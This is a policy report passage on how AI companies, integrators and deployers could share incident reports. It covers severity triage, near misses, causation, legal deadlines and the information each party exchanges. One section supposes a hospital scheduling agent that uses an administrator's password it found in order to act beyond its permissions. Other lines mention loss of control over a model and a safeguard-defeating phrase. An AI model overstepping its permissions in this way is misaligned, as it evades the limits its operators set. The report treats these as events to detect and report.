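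Two of the five escalated incidents involved widespread harm. In one, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. In the other, about 500,000 people a week who used ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single image or conversation would have fallen below the severity threshold. Both incidents qualified for escalation under the framework only because one criterion let the assessors group events with the same root cause.

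The test is small, and the framework's designers also chose the incidents, so it cannot show how often the rules would fail in practice. But it reveals a problem with assessing reports one at a time. A safety agreement should let a company submit a group report without naming each person affected, and require somebody to check minor cases regularly for patterns. The model provider is best placed to look for patterns across products.

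A group report needs to include how much people used the product. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rising number of incidents may mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that people have become more likely to report problems. California requires self-driving car companies to report collisions and publishes the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The integrator of the letter tool could report omissions per thousand letters. The model provider could not easily calculate this, because it may not know which requests were for letters.

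For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues recommend an approach from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. An AI company could similarly respond to an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Companies would first have to agree on definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure psychological risks in overlapping but different ways. But a harm that was already common when the company set its tolerance might never trigger a response, so the agreement should require the companies to justify the starting level.

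#### Near misses

In a near miss, something dangerous happens but nobody is hurt, as when a pharmacist notices the missing blood thinner in time. Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that "did or could have caused harm", while the AI Act counts only actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

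Near misses are valuable because they reveal the same faults as accidents without harming a patient. In the stress test, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. A criterion for near misses produced an alert for this case, which the flowchart might otherwise have discarded.

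But if every wrong answer that somebody corrected counted as a near miss, the companies would receive more reports than they could review. A reasonable test is whether the error could have caused serious harm if one person had not caught it. The missing blood thinner would qualify, but a misspelt street name usually would not. Staff may also hide near misses that reflect badly on them. A safety agreement could follow aviation's no-blame approach and bar the companies from treating a near-miss report as an admission of fault.

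#### An agent's unauthorised act with no victim

AI agents can break rules without hurting anyone. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to move some appointments. The appointments are correct and no patient is harmed, so a report in the format used for drugs would have no patient to name. The incident still matters because the agent might use the password for something worse. The proposed form therefore accepts a computer system as the affected party. The report would name the account the agent used and the limit it ignored.

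Some events deserve a fast response even if nobody can identify any harm. The developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm that follows elsewhere. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested calls for immediate escalation when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when somebody steals a model's weights, or when the developer loses control of a model. They based this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases they have.

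Minor overreach by agents is likely to be common, so a contract should define which acts to report. The definition could cover any act that the user or operator had forbidden, or that bypassed a security control. Cases where an agent merely misunderstood an instruction would go into the ordinary error log.

#### Deliberate misuse

Victims of AI-assisted fraud can rarely name the product involved, and public records often lack this information too. *Whose Risks Count?* classifies 3,828 of its 9,001 incidents as malicious use, and 1,706 of those (45 percent) have no provider or deployer on record. If a valid report had to name a product, nearly half of these malicious-use cases would not qualify.

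The form should allow "product unknown" as an answer when there is good reason to think somebody used AI. A shared hub could then ask model providers to search their records for the fraudulent messages. Since fraudsters will not report themselves, providers also need to draw reports from their own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of automated alerts already burden the people who check them, so an alert should become a report only after a person has reviewed it.

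### Deciding what is serious

For bodily harm, AI companies could use the drug industry's definition almost unchanged. Hospitals already know how to tell whether an event killed someone or prolonged a hospital stay. Other harms need a different test. A benefits system that wrongly stops a family's payments may leave them unable to pay rent, and a faulty face match may put an innocent person in jail. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers more than bodily harm, but a helpdesk cannot easily apply some of its terms.

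Gomez and colleagues criticise existing laws as either too vague or too extreme. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without giving developers a way to measure it. A company applying the part about fundamental rights must work out which legal obligations are relevant and what a breach of each would look like in its data. California's law sets clear numerical thresholds, but they are too high to cover moderate but real harm.

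The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms offer a possible middle way. They use several measurable thresholds, including more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. An AI agreement could use similar thresholds for service failures and financial losses. They would be a poor test for injuries, because one death is serious even if no other user is harmed.

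Scoring harm by category can also miss serious cases whose effects fall into several categories. In the stress test, the deepfake and psychological cases each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4, the threshold for severe harm, even though regulators had clearly treated both harms as severe. A triage form should let the assessor mark a case as serious because of its combined effects.

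The companies would then need to agree on what each result triggers:

- For serious harm, the integrator informs the model provider urgently and starts any report that the law requires.
- For a near miss or unauthorised act that could have caused serious harm, the integrator informs the model provider just as urgently, but files with a regulator only if the law requires it.
- For minor harm, the integrator logs the case and sends it to the model provider in a regular batch, so that somebody can look for patterns.
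- For an incomplete report, the integrator keeps the case open and tries to get the missing information.

The deployer should judge seriousness first, because it can see what happened to the person. The other companies should be able to raise that rating but not lower it on their own. A model provider that sees the same fault in three hospitals may have good reason to treat a minor case as serious, but it has less reason to overrule a doctor who says a patient nearly died.

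### Working out what caused it

A drug assessor usually asks whether one substance contributed to one reaction, but many parts of the hospital's letter tool could have caused the blood thinner to be left out of the letter. The software may have failed to retrieve the medication list from the patient's record, or a connection to the pharmacy database may have timed out. The integrator's prompt may have limited letters to one page. The model may also have received everything it needed and still omitted the drug. A doctor then signed the letter without noticing the omission.

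Several of these causes may have contributed, so it would be pointless to insist on one. Perhaps the trouble arose only for customers who had both the one-page limit and the model provider's update. Each company could then truthfully claim that its own component worked well until it was combined with the other's.

The hospital can best judge whether the faulty letter contributed to the stroke, because that is a medical question. The integrator and the model provider should work out which parts of the product made the letter faulty. A reasonable suspicion that the letter contributed to the stroke should be enough to require a report. If the companies had to find the source of the fault before reporting, they might spend weeks arguing while other hospitals kept using the tool.

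The integrator is best able to start investigating the second question, because it can change one part at a time. It can run the same request again, give the model the full medication list directly, remove the one-page limit, or try an earlier version of the model if one is still available. It should repeat each test many times, because a model can give different answers to the same request. If the model omits the blood thinner in 8 of 100 attempts with the page limit and in none without it, the limit probably contributed. The model provider can then check whether the update made such omissions more common, and whether other customers have seen them.

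*Whose Risks Count?* instructs its coders to identify the component that failed before identifying its supplier, and warns them that the "product in the headline is not automatically the component". Triage staff could follow the same order, which would discourage them from blaming the best-known company.

Such tests are not possible in every case. For psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. A person in crisis may have talked to a chatbot for months, and removing one message would not show what would otherwise have happened. Starting triage with a strict test of causation is therefore risky, because assessors might discard such a case before considering how serious it was. The framework in the stress test starts with causation but allows for different levels of confidence.

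A contract could deal with doubt by recording each suspected cause as "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues describe a system for classifying AI failures that already uses these labels. The model provider and the integrator each have an interest in finding that their own software was not to blame. The drug industry's practice of keeping both opinions on file would therefore suit AI well. Either company could disagree with the other's findings, but its disagreement would not close the case.

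### Deciding what is expected

Because AI models have no approved label, an AI agreement would have to create its own baseline. The model provider could list the model's known failures, and the integrator could list those of its product. A failure on neither list would be considered unexpected and would be investigated first.

The danger is that companies would write warnings broad enough to cover everything. *Whose Risks Count?* shows how easily this can happen by comparing AI incidents with the risks that companies had already described to investors. In a sample of 94 incidents where a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand, one coder judged that 46 of the warnings described that kind of harm for the same kind of system or use, 43 were only general statements, and five did not match. One of the general statements was Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed",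 which the study had matched to its Bing chatbot making things up in long conversations.

Companies write those filings for investors rather than users, so safety documents may be more precise. But a similar sentence in a model's documentation would make almost any failure count as expected. The agreement should count a failure as expected only if the list describes the type of error, the kind of task and the worst outcome the company knows of. "May omit items from long medication lists" is specific enough about the error and the task, while "may produce inaccurate results" is not. As under the drug rule on fatal reactions, a death would still be unexpected if the list mentioned only inconvenience.

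Even a precise list of known faults should not delay a serious report. The American rule, which reserves the short deadline for unexpected reactions, relies on a label that a regulator has approved. Without that check, an AI company could give itself more time by adding to its own list. The EU's approach is safer for AI because every serious case would get the short deadline, and the list would only help companies decide what to investigate first. They would still have to watch for known faults that become more frequent, such as an omission that affected one letter in 10,000 last month and one in 100 this month.

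## Deadlines and the moment the clock starts

Companies that agree on a reporting deadline also need to agree on when it starts. Suppose the hospital learns on 1 March that its letter tool may have caused the stroke, and tells the integrator on 12 March. With a shared clock, the hospital's knowledge counts as the integrator's, so a 15-day deadline expires on 16 March, four days after the integrator first hears of the case. With separate clocks, the integrator's 15 days start when the hospital tells it, and the deadline is 27 March.

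### Shared clocks in drug safety

Drug regulators apply one reporting clock to a company and its contractors. Under the European Medicines Agency's E2D guideline, day zero is the date when anyone working for the licence holder has enough information to meet the four minimum criteria for a report. That includes "service providers and other contractual partners" acting on its behalf. Module VI, the EU's guidance on handling reports of drug reactions, takes the same approach. A superseded edition expressly covers medical representatives and contractors, and it counts weekends and public holidays. If a contractor's call centre hears about a serious reaction on a Saturday, the licence holder's 15 days begin that Saturday, even if its safety staff don't see the report until Tuesday.

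It is less clear whether the rule covers a partner with its own licence. A call centre acts on the holder's behalf, but company B, which sells the drug in Japan under its own licence, mostly acts for itself. Singer and colleagues explain that Japan lets the local partner start a new clock when it receives a case from abroad, while other countries keep the date on which the first partner received it. If B hears about the liver failure in Osaka on Monday and tells A on Friday, A may already have lost four of its 15 days. Partners that sell in many countries therefore tend to negotiate terms based on the strictest rule that applies to any of them.

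The source of a report also affects day zero. Under the E2D guideline, when someone describes a reaction on a drug company's own website, the clock starts on the day of the post, whether or not anyone at the company has read it. On other websites, the clock starts only when the company finds the case and has the minimum facts. An integrator that adopted this rule would have to check its own user forum every day or two. A bare thumbs-down rating would not start the clock, because it doesn't describe an event or identify anyone affected.

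### Separate clocks in data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets separate deadlines for reporting data breaches for controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data for them. Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", with no limit in hours.

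Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy regulators, treats the controller as aware once the processor has informed it. In a 2017 draft, the board's predecessor proposed that the controller would in principle be aware as soon as the processor was, but it dropped the idea from the final version.

Separate clocks are fairer to a small customer of a large supplier, because a clinic cannot report a breach it has not heard about and has little power to make a cloud company hurry. But the regulator has to wait for both companies. If Anthropic used all of the 48 hours it promises customers and the customer then used its own 72 hours, the regulator would hear about the breach five days after Anthropic did. OpenAI promises to act without undue delay, which sets no fixed limit on the total time.

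### The dispute over Article 73

Lawyers could disagree about when the clock starts under Article 73 of the AI Act. In the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the 15-day reporting period runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The provider here is the integrator, because it is the company responsible for the finished system.

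There is a good textual argument for a shared clock. The same paragraph requires an immediate report once the provider has established a likely causal link, but it mentions the deployer only in the outer limit. This suggests that the deployer's awareness matters even when the integrator files the report. This reading would also prevent a slow deployer from keeping the authority waiting indefinitely.

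On the other hand, "where applicable" may refer only to cases where the deployer has taken over the reporting duty because it cannot reach the integrator. Paragraph 5 uses the same phrase to describe who may submit an incomplete first report, and there it must mean a deployer that is doing the reporting itself. On this reading, each company's clock starts when that company learns of the incident.

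The European Commission's draft guidance is inconsistent about whose awareness starts the clock. Its summary of the three deadlines counts from when the provider became aware and doesn't mention the deployer, but its passage on critical infrastructure refers to when the "provider/deployer" became aware. The case for separate clocks seems slightly better, given paragraph 5 and the Commission's summary. But the guidance is only a draft, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act means, so an integrator that relied on the longer period would be taking a risk.

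A shared clock under Article 73 would also go further than drug law. There, a contractor's knowledge counts as the licence holder's because the contractor works for the holder. A hospital that prescribes the drug does not work for the holder, so if it takes three weeks to report a reaction, the holder still gets its full 15 days. Under a shared clock, an integrator would lose time when its customers, whom it cannot supervise, reported late, and a contract would be its main protection.

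The companies also need to agree on what someone must know before the clock starts. The hospital knew about the stroke on the day it happened, but may not have suspected the letter until a pharmacist reviewed the case a week later. Drug law avoids this problem because its minimum criteria for a report include a suspect medicine. An AI agreement could similarly start the clock when staff at any of the companies have enough information for a minimum AI report. The contract could not change the legal deadline, but the companies would all count from the same date.

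### The deadline arithmetic

Suppose the sender takes *a* days to pass a case on, the recipient needs *b* days to prepare its report, and the law allows *T* days. With a shared clock, the recipient can file on time only if:

*a* + *b* ≤ *T*

If the law allows 15 days and the recipient needs six, the sender can take at most nine, so each extra day one company negotiates leaves the other with one day less.

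With separate clocks, the only condition is *b* ≤ *T*. Since *a* has no limit, the sender could wait three months and the recipient could still file on time. The authority would receive the report *a* + *b* days after the sender learned of the case. If the contract capped *a* at five days, that total would be at most 20 days.

In a longer chain with a shared clock, the delays add up:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *b* ≤ *T*

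Suppose an AI tool contributes to a serious and irreversible failure in an electricity network, which Article 73 requires to be reported within two days. The network operator takes 24 hours to tell the integrator, the integrator takes another 24 to ask the model provider what happened, and the model provider takes 24 more to reply. These steps take 72 hours, so the 48-hour deadline passes before anyone has written the report. EU rules on counting days can add some hours, and more over a weekend, but a contract shouldn't depend on that. To leave six of the 48 hours for writing, each step could take no more than 14 hours.

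The companies can save time by sending notices in parallel. If the operator alerts the integrator and the model provider at the same time, the delay is only as long as the slower notice takes. They can save more time by filing before the model provider replies. The integrator could then report what the operator saw and explain the cause later.

Deadlines set in business days are also easy to misjudge. A promise to forward cases within five business days allows seven calendar days if the case arrives on a weekday, and longer if there is a public holiday. Seven days is nearly half of a 15-day legal limit.

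### What drug companies agree in practice

The best evidence on how companies divide the time is the TransCelerate survey by Singer and colleagues. They invited 20 large drug companies to supply data from up to 30 agreements each, so that no single company would dominate the results. Eighteen supplied data on 378 agreements. Of these, 267 set time limits for cases from clinical trials and 326 set them for medicines already on sale.

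For trials, the survey covered serious events that somebody had linked to the drug. International standards generally give a trial's sponsor seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, and 15 days to report any other serious unexpected reaction. The table compares the survey's results with the usual legal limits.

| Type of case | Usual legal limit | Agreed time for exchange |
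|---|---|---|
| Trial, fatal or life-threatening | 7 days | Day 4 or 5 in 79% of agreements, in both directions |
| Trial, other serious | 15 days | Day 8, 9 or 10 in 72% of agreements when the surveyed company sent the case, and 69% when its partner did |
| On sale, serious | 15 days | Common limits ranged from day 1 to day 30 |
| On sale, non-serious | 90 days in the EU | Common limits ranged from day 1 to day 60 |

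The percentages for trials come from about 250 of the 378 agreements. For medicines on sale, the survey counted companies instead of agreements, and it listed a time limit only if at least five companies used it. For these medicines, the survey therefore shows the range of common limits but not which limit most agreements contain.

The trial figures fit the arithmetic well. If the sender uses four or five days of a seven-day limit, the recipient has two or three left. For other serious trial cases, the recipient has five to seven days.

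The variation in time limits for medicines on sale is harder to explain. A 30-day limit for serious cases was common only for solicited cases, and the survey combined cases that somebody had linked to the drug with cases that nobody had. Unlinked solicited cases don't need an urgent report, so the 30-day limits may not conflict with the 15-day law. For spontaneous reports, partners commonly had no more than 10 days to send serious cases to the surveyed companies, while some of those companies had 12 or 15 days to send cases to their partners. A recipient that gets a case on day 15 can meet a 15-day limit only if its own clock starts that day or somebody else files the report.

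Singer and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the partners' roles. A distributor with no duty to file usually has to send cases quickly, because the licence holder needs the remaining time to file. A company that reassesses every case it receives, or forwards cases to an outside contractor, also wants them sooner. Partners may also disagree about what the regulations require.

The survey has serious limits as a guide. It did not cover how companies define day zero, so a five-day limit might run from different dates in two agreements. Nor did it cover the countries or products involved, or whether a third company had a role. It measured what companies had promised, not how quickly they sent cases or whether faster exchange protected patients. It was not intended to recommend any particular time limit. For AI companies, it is more useful as an example of how to divide a deadline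 than as a source of numbers to copy.

Better technology could make some of this bargaining unnecessary. Singer and colleagues suggest a shared store of cases, where the company that receives a report processes it once and its partners can see it immediately. This would reduce *a* to almost nothing, but the partners would still need time to assess the case.

### Faster deadlines in finance

Banks and other financial firms have much shorter reporting deadlines than drug companies, and some of their rules also apply directly to suppliers. In 2021, three US banking regulators adopted a rule that requires a bank to report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has happened. The bank's service providers must separately tell affected banks as soon as possible after determining that an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, their services for four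 hours or more.

This partly fixes the weakness of separate clocks, since the supplier cannot keep quiet just because its contract doesn't mention incidents. But the rule doesn't give the supplier a deadline in hours, so the bank may still want one in the contract.

When a reporting deadline runs from a company's own determination, the company can gain time by delaying that determination. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms, reduces this problem with a second time limit. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A firm can still gain time, because if it classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that point. DORA does not require the firm's technology supplier to file the report, but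 it does require their contract to oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects its service.

| Rule | First report | Later reports | Supplier's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware | Further details in stages | Tell the controller without undue delay |
| US bank rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a qualifying incident has occurred | No set schedule | Tell affected banks as soon as possible |
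| DORA | 4 hours after classification and, in most cases, within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report within a month | Help the firm, under terms the contract must include |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness, then a final report within a month of that | Report its own incidents if the law covers it |

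Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It also sets deadlines of 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a notice.

These deadlines are short partly because a bank usually notices an outage at once. A link between a discharge letter and a stroke takes longer to spot, and someone with medical training has to assess it. A safety agreement could reasonably copy the 24-hour warning for serious injuries, but the warning should contain only what the deployer already knows.

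One failure may also trigger several reporting deadlines. If a fault in a bank's loan software exposes customers' data and discriminates against some of them, the bank could have to report under DORA, the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission's draft form for AI incidents has a field that shows the authority which other reports the company owes, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The contract should require the provider and deployer to exchange information in time to meet the shortest deadline that applies.

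### First reports, follow-ups and final reports

Short deadlines work only if the first report can leave out the cause. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report but sets no date for the complete one. For example, under the European Commission's draft guidance, if it is still unclear after two days whether damage to critical infrastructure is irreversible, the company should send an initial report instead of waiting.

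Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline for drugs, a medically relevant update starts a new clock for the follow-up report. If a case that seemed minor turns out to be serious, day zero for the urgent report is the day the company learns that it is serious. Correcting a mistake in an earlier report does not start a new clock unless the company has received new information.

An AI agreement could use the same rules. If the model provider finds that an update caused the omission in the letter, that finding would start the clock for a follow-up report to the authority, but it would not extend the deadline for the first report, which the integrator should already have sent.

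The agreement needs separate time limits for giving notice, which should take hours, and for explaining the cause, which may take days or weeks. The model provider should also have a short limit for answering urgent questions, because the draft guidance expects the integrator to respond to the authorities within 24 hours during an investigation. If the authority asks when the model last changed, the integrator may have to get the answer from the model provider and pass it on within those 24 hours. If the provider doesn't know yet, telling the integrator so would be better than not replying.

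Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the model provider takes two weeks to explain the fault, the authority may already have restricted the product based on incomplete information.

### When the integrator doesn't answer

The draft guidance proposes interpreting the deployer's duty to inform the integrator "immediately" as a duty to do so within 24 hours. If the integrator then fails to answer within 24 hours, the deployer counts as unable to reach it and takes over the integrator's reporting obligations.

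In the most urgent cases, this leaves no time to report. A deployer that used its full 24 hours and then waited another 24 for an answer would inherit the duty 48 hours after it became aware of the incident, just as a two-day deadline expired. With a 10-day limit, it would have eight days left, but it might also have to investigate software it cannot inspect.

The draft does not define what counts as an answer. An automatic reply from the integrator's helpdesk might count, in which case the duty would stay with the integrator even though its staff had not read the message. The draft also does not cover a model provider that ignores the integrator's questions. In that case, the integrator keeps its own reporting duty and has to do its best without the answers.

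A contract could deal with both problems by requiring each company to staff a safety contact point at all hours and to have a named person acknowledge urgent reports within, say, four hours. It should also name a senior manager to call if nobody acknowledges a report in time.

### An invented incident, with and without an agreement

The following incident is hypothetical, and its timings show where delays can arise, not how long companies usually take. It is set in March 2028, when the AI Act's postponed duties for Annex III systems will apply.

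A clinic in Dublin uses an app that tells patients how urgently they need care. A software company in Cork launched the app in January 2028 and built it on a language model from a company in California. The AI Act treats the model as posing systemic risk, and the model's provider has signed the EU's code of practice. This example assumes that the app is an emergency triage system under Annex III and not a medical device. A real product like this might well be a device, and an injury would fall under the medical device rules instead.

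On Friday evening, a patient with fever, confusion and rapid breathing asks the app for advice. These are signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but the app recommends rest and a visit to a doctor on Monday. The next day, an ambulance takes the patient to intensive care. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, a nurse reads the conversation and suspects that the app's advice contributed to the harm. The clinic stops using the app, but other clinics keep using it. The clinic does not know that the model provider updated the model two days before the conversation.

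Under an agreement, the clinic has 12 hours to phone the integrator's safety line, and the integrator then has 12 hours to tell the model provider. The model provider must save its evidence at once, answer urgent questions within 12 hours and give its first findings within 72 hours. In the table, a dagger (†) marks steps that depend on AI Act duties not yet in force in December 2026, or on the draft guidance about them.

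| Time | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 6 March | The nurse suspects the app | The nurse suspects the app |
| Hour 2 | The clinic's managers discuss whom to tell | The clinic phones the integrator's safety line |
| Hour 6 | No change | The integrator tells the model provider, which saves its record of the conversation |
| Hour 24 | The clinic emails the integrator's helpdesk, just within the draft guidance's limit† | The integrator is testing the conversation on both versions of the model |
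| Hour 30 | The helpdesk suggests restarting the app | The integrator sends the Irish authority an incomplete report†, then switches the app to the earlier version of the model |
| Hour 48 | The helpdesk has answered, so the reporting duty stays with the integrator† | The authority asks when the model changed |
| Hour 60 | No change | The integrator replies within 24 hours†, using the model provider's answer |
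| Hour 78 | No change | The model provider confirms that the update weakened its advice on sepsis and warns other integrators |
| Day 7 | A manager at the integrator reads the helpdesk ticket | The model provider reports to the AI Office, under a duty already in force |
| Day 8 | The manager sends the model provider a question through its ordinary support form | The integrator continues its investigation |
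| Day 14 | The integrator files an incomplete report† and switches the app to the earlier version | The integrator files a complete report† |
| Day 21 | The model provider's engineers read the question and learn that their model was involved | No further action |

Because the integrator and the model provider belong to different corporate groups, the integrator reports to the Irish authority, not the AI Office. California would not require a report, because one injury is far below its threshold.

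Without an agreement, nobody can be sure when the integrator's 15 days expire. The deadline is 21 March if they run from the nurse's suspicion, or 22 March if they run from the clinic's email to the helpdesk. The integrator might argue that it became aware only when the manager read the ticket, which would move the deadline to 28 March. Drug regulators would reject that argument, because any employee's knowledge counts. The integrator files on 20 March and meets all three deadlines, but with two more days of delay it would have missed the earliest.

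The integrator could therefore comply with the law while its app gave other clinics the same dangerous advice for two weeks. Under the agreement, those clinics get the earlier version of the model on 7 March, 13 days sooner. Filing early helps because Article 73 restricts changes to the system until the integrator has told the authorities.

An agreement makes an even larger difference to when the model provider reports. Under the code of practice, the provider has 15 days to report serious harm to health after learning that its model was involved. Without an agreement, it learns this on 27 March, so its deadline is 11 April. With one, it knows about the suspicion on 6 March and reports a week later. Its other customers also get a warning on 9 March rather than after 27 March.

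The agreement can't help before somebody becomes suspicious. If the nurse had not read the conversation, no clock would have started in either version.

The deadline is less clear if the patient dies on 14 March, since the limit for a death is 10 days. The report is due on 16 March if the limit runs from the nurse's suspicion, or 24 March if it runs from the death. Article 73 doesn't specify which date applies when an injury becomes fatal. Without an agreement, the integrator's report on 20 March might be four days late, and the integrator might not know about the death. With an agreement that required updates on the patient's condition, the integrator would have filed its first report a week before the death and could send a follow-up as soon as the clinic called.

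## What each party must tell the other

The companies have to agree on what each message contains as well as when it is due. Drug partners send reports of individual cases to the company that holds the safety database, and that company sends back what it has learned from all the cases together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms require neither the individual reports nor the combined findings.

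### The two flows in medicines

Drug companies send case reports in the E2B format, which has separate fields for the patient, the reaction, each medicine and its dose, the dates, any test results, the outcome and a written account of the case. The case number stays the same when one company forwards the report to another. If the sender withholds a detail for privacy reasons, a code in the field shows this.

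The information the database holder sends back usually concerns many patients. A safety signal is evidence that a medicine may cause a reaction nobody had linked to it, or may cause a known one more often than people thought. The database holder tells its partners about a signal so that they can look for similar cases and work out what their own regulators expect. It also sends periodic summaries of cases, with estimates of how many people took the medicine and an updated assessment of whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

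Licence holders have to tell their partners about label changes because each controls the label only in its own territory. If company A adds a warning about liver failure in Europe and doesn't tell company B, which holds the licence in Japan, patients there keep taking the same drug without the warning. Urgent restrictions are for dangers that can't wait for the normal procedure, such as when doctors must immediately stop giving a drug to pregnant women. In the EU, a licence holder that imposes one must inform the regulator at once, and can treat it as accepted if the regulator doesn't object within 24 hours.

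### What the deployer and integrator should send

The minimum report that opens a case can omit the model's name and version, but investigators need them. The table lists what the deployer and integrator should send next. It draws partly on the logging guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend recording inputs, outputs, version identifiers, configuration settings and changes to an agent's tool access.

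| Information | Who usually has it | Why the model provider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, time of the request and its reference number | Integrator | To establish which model answered and find any surviving log |
| Configuration, including standing instructions, length limits and documents the software retrieved | Integrator | The same model behaves differently under different instructions |
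| Prompts and outputs | Integrator, sometimes the deployer | To compare what the model received with what it produced |
| Tool actions, such as files opened or messages sent | Integrator | An agent can do harm that its written answer doesn't mention |
| Safeguards in place | Integrator for software filters, deployer for human checks | To tell a safeguard that failed from one that was never there |
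| Outcome | Deployer | To judge how serious the case is |
| Steps taken | Both | To know whether people are still at risk and what has changed since |

In the stroke case, the integrator's file might show that its software gave the model all 14 of the patient's medicines, told it to keep the letter to one page, and got back a letter listing 13. The hospital would add what happened to the patient and say that its staff now check every medication list by hand.

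For an agent, investigators also need the order of its actions, the permissions it held and what each tool returned. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support such tracing. The integrator should log each action as it happens, because it may not be able to reconstruct the sequence later.

Some of these details will be uncertain at first. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. A contract could add "withheld", as E2B does, so that the model provider knows when to ask for more.

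Model providers may need this information for their own incident reports. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to report nine items about a serious incident, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Signatories need only provide these to the best of their knowledge, but a provider with no log of the conversation might have to leave much of the report blank without the integrator's help.

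### What the model provider should send back

The return flow should cover at least the following:

- known failures, described by type of error, kind of task and worst known outcome
- similar incidents at other customers, in anonymised form, with the number of cases, when they began and the conditions they shared
- changes to the model's behaviour, with the date and version, and advance notice where possible
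- withdrawals, with the versions affected, the time they stop working and what replaces them
- recommended fixes, and whether the provider has tested them

The model documentation that Article 53 requires, and that the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers, already includes part of the first item. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have been uneven in adopting model cards and system cards, which describe intended uses and limits. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

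The return flow matters most to a deployer that has seen only one case. Suppose the letter tool drops a medicine from one letter in 10,000, and the hospital writes 5,000 letters a year. It can expect half an omission a year on average. If the omissions occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* in a year is:

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−0.5) × 0.5^*k* / *k*!

The hospital therefore has a 61 percent chance of no omissions, a 30 percent chance of one, and a 9 percent chance of two or more. With one case, it can't tell a recurring fault from a one-off error, and it may conclude that the doctor who signed the letter was careless. Across 200 such hospitals, the same fault would cause about 100 omissions a year. Even if staff noticed and reported only a tenth of them, the model provider would have ten cases to compare.

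If the provider tells the hospital that five other customers have seen the same omission since a particular update, the hospital might stop using the tool that afternoon. A reply that nobody else has reported it would be weaker evidence, because other customers may not have noticed it. The provider should explain what it searched, particularly if many of its customers have switched off data retention.

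Providers will often suspect a fault before they can confirm it. A reasonable rule would require them to warn customers early if the fault could cause serious harm and customers could act on the warning, for example by adding a human check. The provider would label the warning as unconfirmed, and later confirm or withdraw it. Less serious suspicions could wait for a periodic summary, since customers would soon stop reading a stream of vague alerts.

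Some warnings could be dangerous. If somebody finds a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards, sending the phrase to thousands of customers would spread it. The provider could instead describe the signs of an attack, recommend a protective setting, and withhold the phrase until it has a fix.

The integrator has to translate the warning into something the hospital can act on before passing it on. For example, "The model may omit items from long lists when the output is short" means little to a ward doctor, so the integrator could instead tell the hospital to check the medication list in every letter written since Tuesday.

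### Comparing two official reporting formats

Companies can adapt an existing reporting format. The European Commission has drafted a form for reports under Article 73 of the AI Act, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader framework for anyone who reports an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, from 88 candidates in four existing sources. The Commission says it aims to align its form with this framework (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the two formats still differ considerably.

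An asterisk in the table marks the OECD's mandatory items. The last column shows who could normally supply the information.

| Subject | Commission's draft form | OECD framework | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report status | Initial, follow-up or final, with the date of the next report | No field | The company filing |
| Dates | Start, end and detection of the incident; when the company realised it was reportable | First known occurrence | Deployer for the event; only the integrator for its own awareness |
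| People reporting | Contact details of the filer, provider and first reporter | Submitter's role, affiliation and relation to the incident* | Each company for itself |
| Product | EU registration number, name, purpose, serial and batch numbers, software version | Name and version; organisations that developed or deployed it | Only the integrator for the product's registration and version |
| Event | One open description covering the fault, effects and likely cause | Title* and description* | Deployer for the effects; integrator for the product's behaviour |
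| Evidence | No field | Supporting material*; steps to reproduce the incident | Whoever holds the logs |
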